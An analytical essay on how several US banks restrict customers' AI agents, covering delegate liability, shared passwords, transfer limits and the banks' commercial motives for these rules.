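The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets customers appoint another person as a delegate and holds them responsible for the delegate's transactions, including those they "did not want or intend", except where the law provides otherwise. So when Wells Fargo made customers answer for their AI agents' mistakes, it extended a rule that already applied to people. Its standard for human approval is also not very strict, since it accepts electronic transfers from a single authorised person even where a cheque from the same account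 would need two signatures.

But human delegates each have their own username and password, and Wells Fargo offers tools to limit what they can do. Some can only view the account, while others can also make transactions. An agent that uses the customer's password has no such limits. A customer can end a delegate's authority by telling the bank and giving it a reasonable chance to act, but if she dismisses an agent, she must also keep proof that she did. Giving agents their own logins with similar limits would bring the standards for agents and delegates closer together.

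Banning shared passwords directly addresses one of the stated risks, that the bank cannot tell who is acting, and customers can still use agents to read their balances and get advice. This part of the policy is sound caution even if Muse makes fewer mistakes than its users, because it addresses a problem other than accuracy.

The ban on moving money goes further than that risk requires. Schwab plans to let outside AI tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to reach other services. Schwab would then know that it was dealing with an agent and could decide what the agent may do, but it still intends to forbid all transfers. It could instead let a client set a limit of, say, $50 per payment and $200 per day to companies she has paid before. In the earlier cost example, payments that small were rarely worth reviewing. A thief could still take control of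 the agent, but could steal at most $200 a day, and only by sending it to a company that the client already pays.

Wells Fargo's terms address the security risk least effectively. They may discourage some customers from using agents, but they don't make a wrong payment less likely once an agent has access to an account. They mainly protect the bank from having to cover the loss. Because customers would bear the losses, the terms may also give the bank less reason to look for faulty agents. A bank can do much more than a customer to detect a fault that affects thousands of accounts.

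None of the four banks has said publicly what evidence would change its policy, so nobody can tell whether they are waiting for proof or simply refusing. JPMorgan says it wants secure connections for agents but has set no timeline for the safeguards. Bank of America has come closer to setting out its terms, because it is writing rules with agent developers on who pays when something goes wrong. It could turn these rules into conditions that a developer can meet. An agent would need its own login, limits that the customer can change, a record of every instruction and a developer that pays when the agent exceeds those limits. The bank could then raise the limits in stages, as it would for its own software.

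The banks gain most from the restrictions. They keep cheap deposits, avoid some losses and face less competition for their own assistants, such as Schwab's Charley. They may also be able to charge for access. JPMorgan has moved to charge companies like Plaid for customer data, and US regulators are reconsidering a 2024 rule that would have banned such fees. National Law Review notes that if the new version allows reasonable fees, banks will have an economic reason to admit agents through a controlled connection. Customers gain some protection from theft but lose the money that a good agent would have earned or saved them.

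A rule can be right even if the bank profits from it. For example, a brokerage that stopped thieves would also keep more deposits. Once agents have secure logins, it will be easier to tell whether a bank is restricting them for security or to keep deposits, because the security argument for treating one transfer differently from another will then depend on its risk. Suppose a bank lets agents pay strangers' invoices but won't let them move $10,000 to the customer's own savings account at another bank. The blocked transfer is safer because the money stays in the customer's name, so the bank would probably be protecting its deposits.
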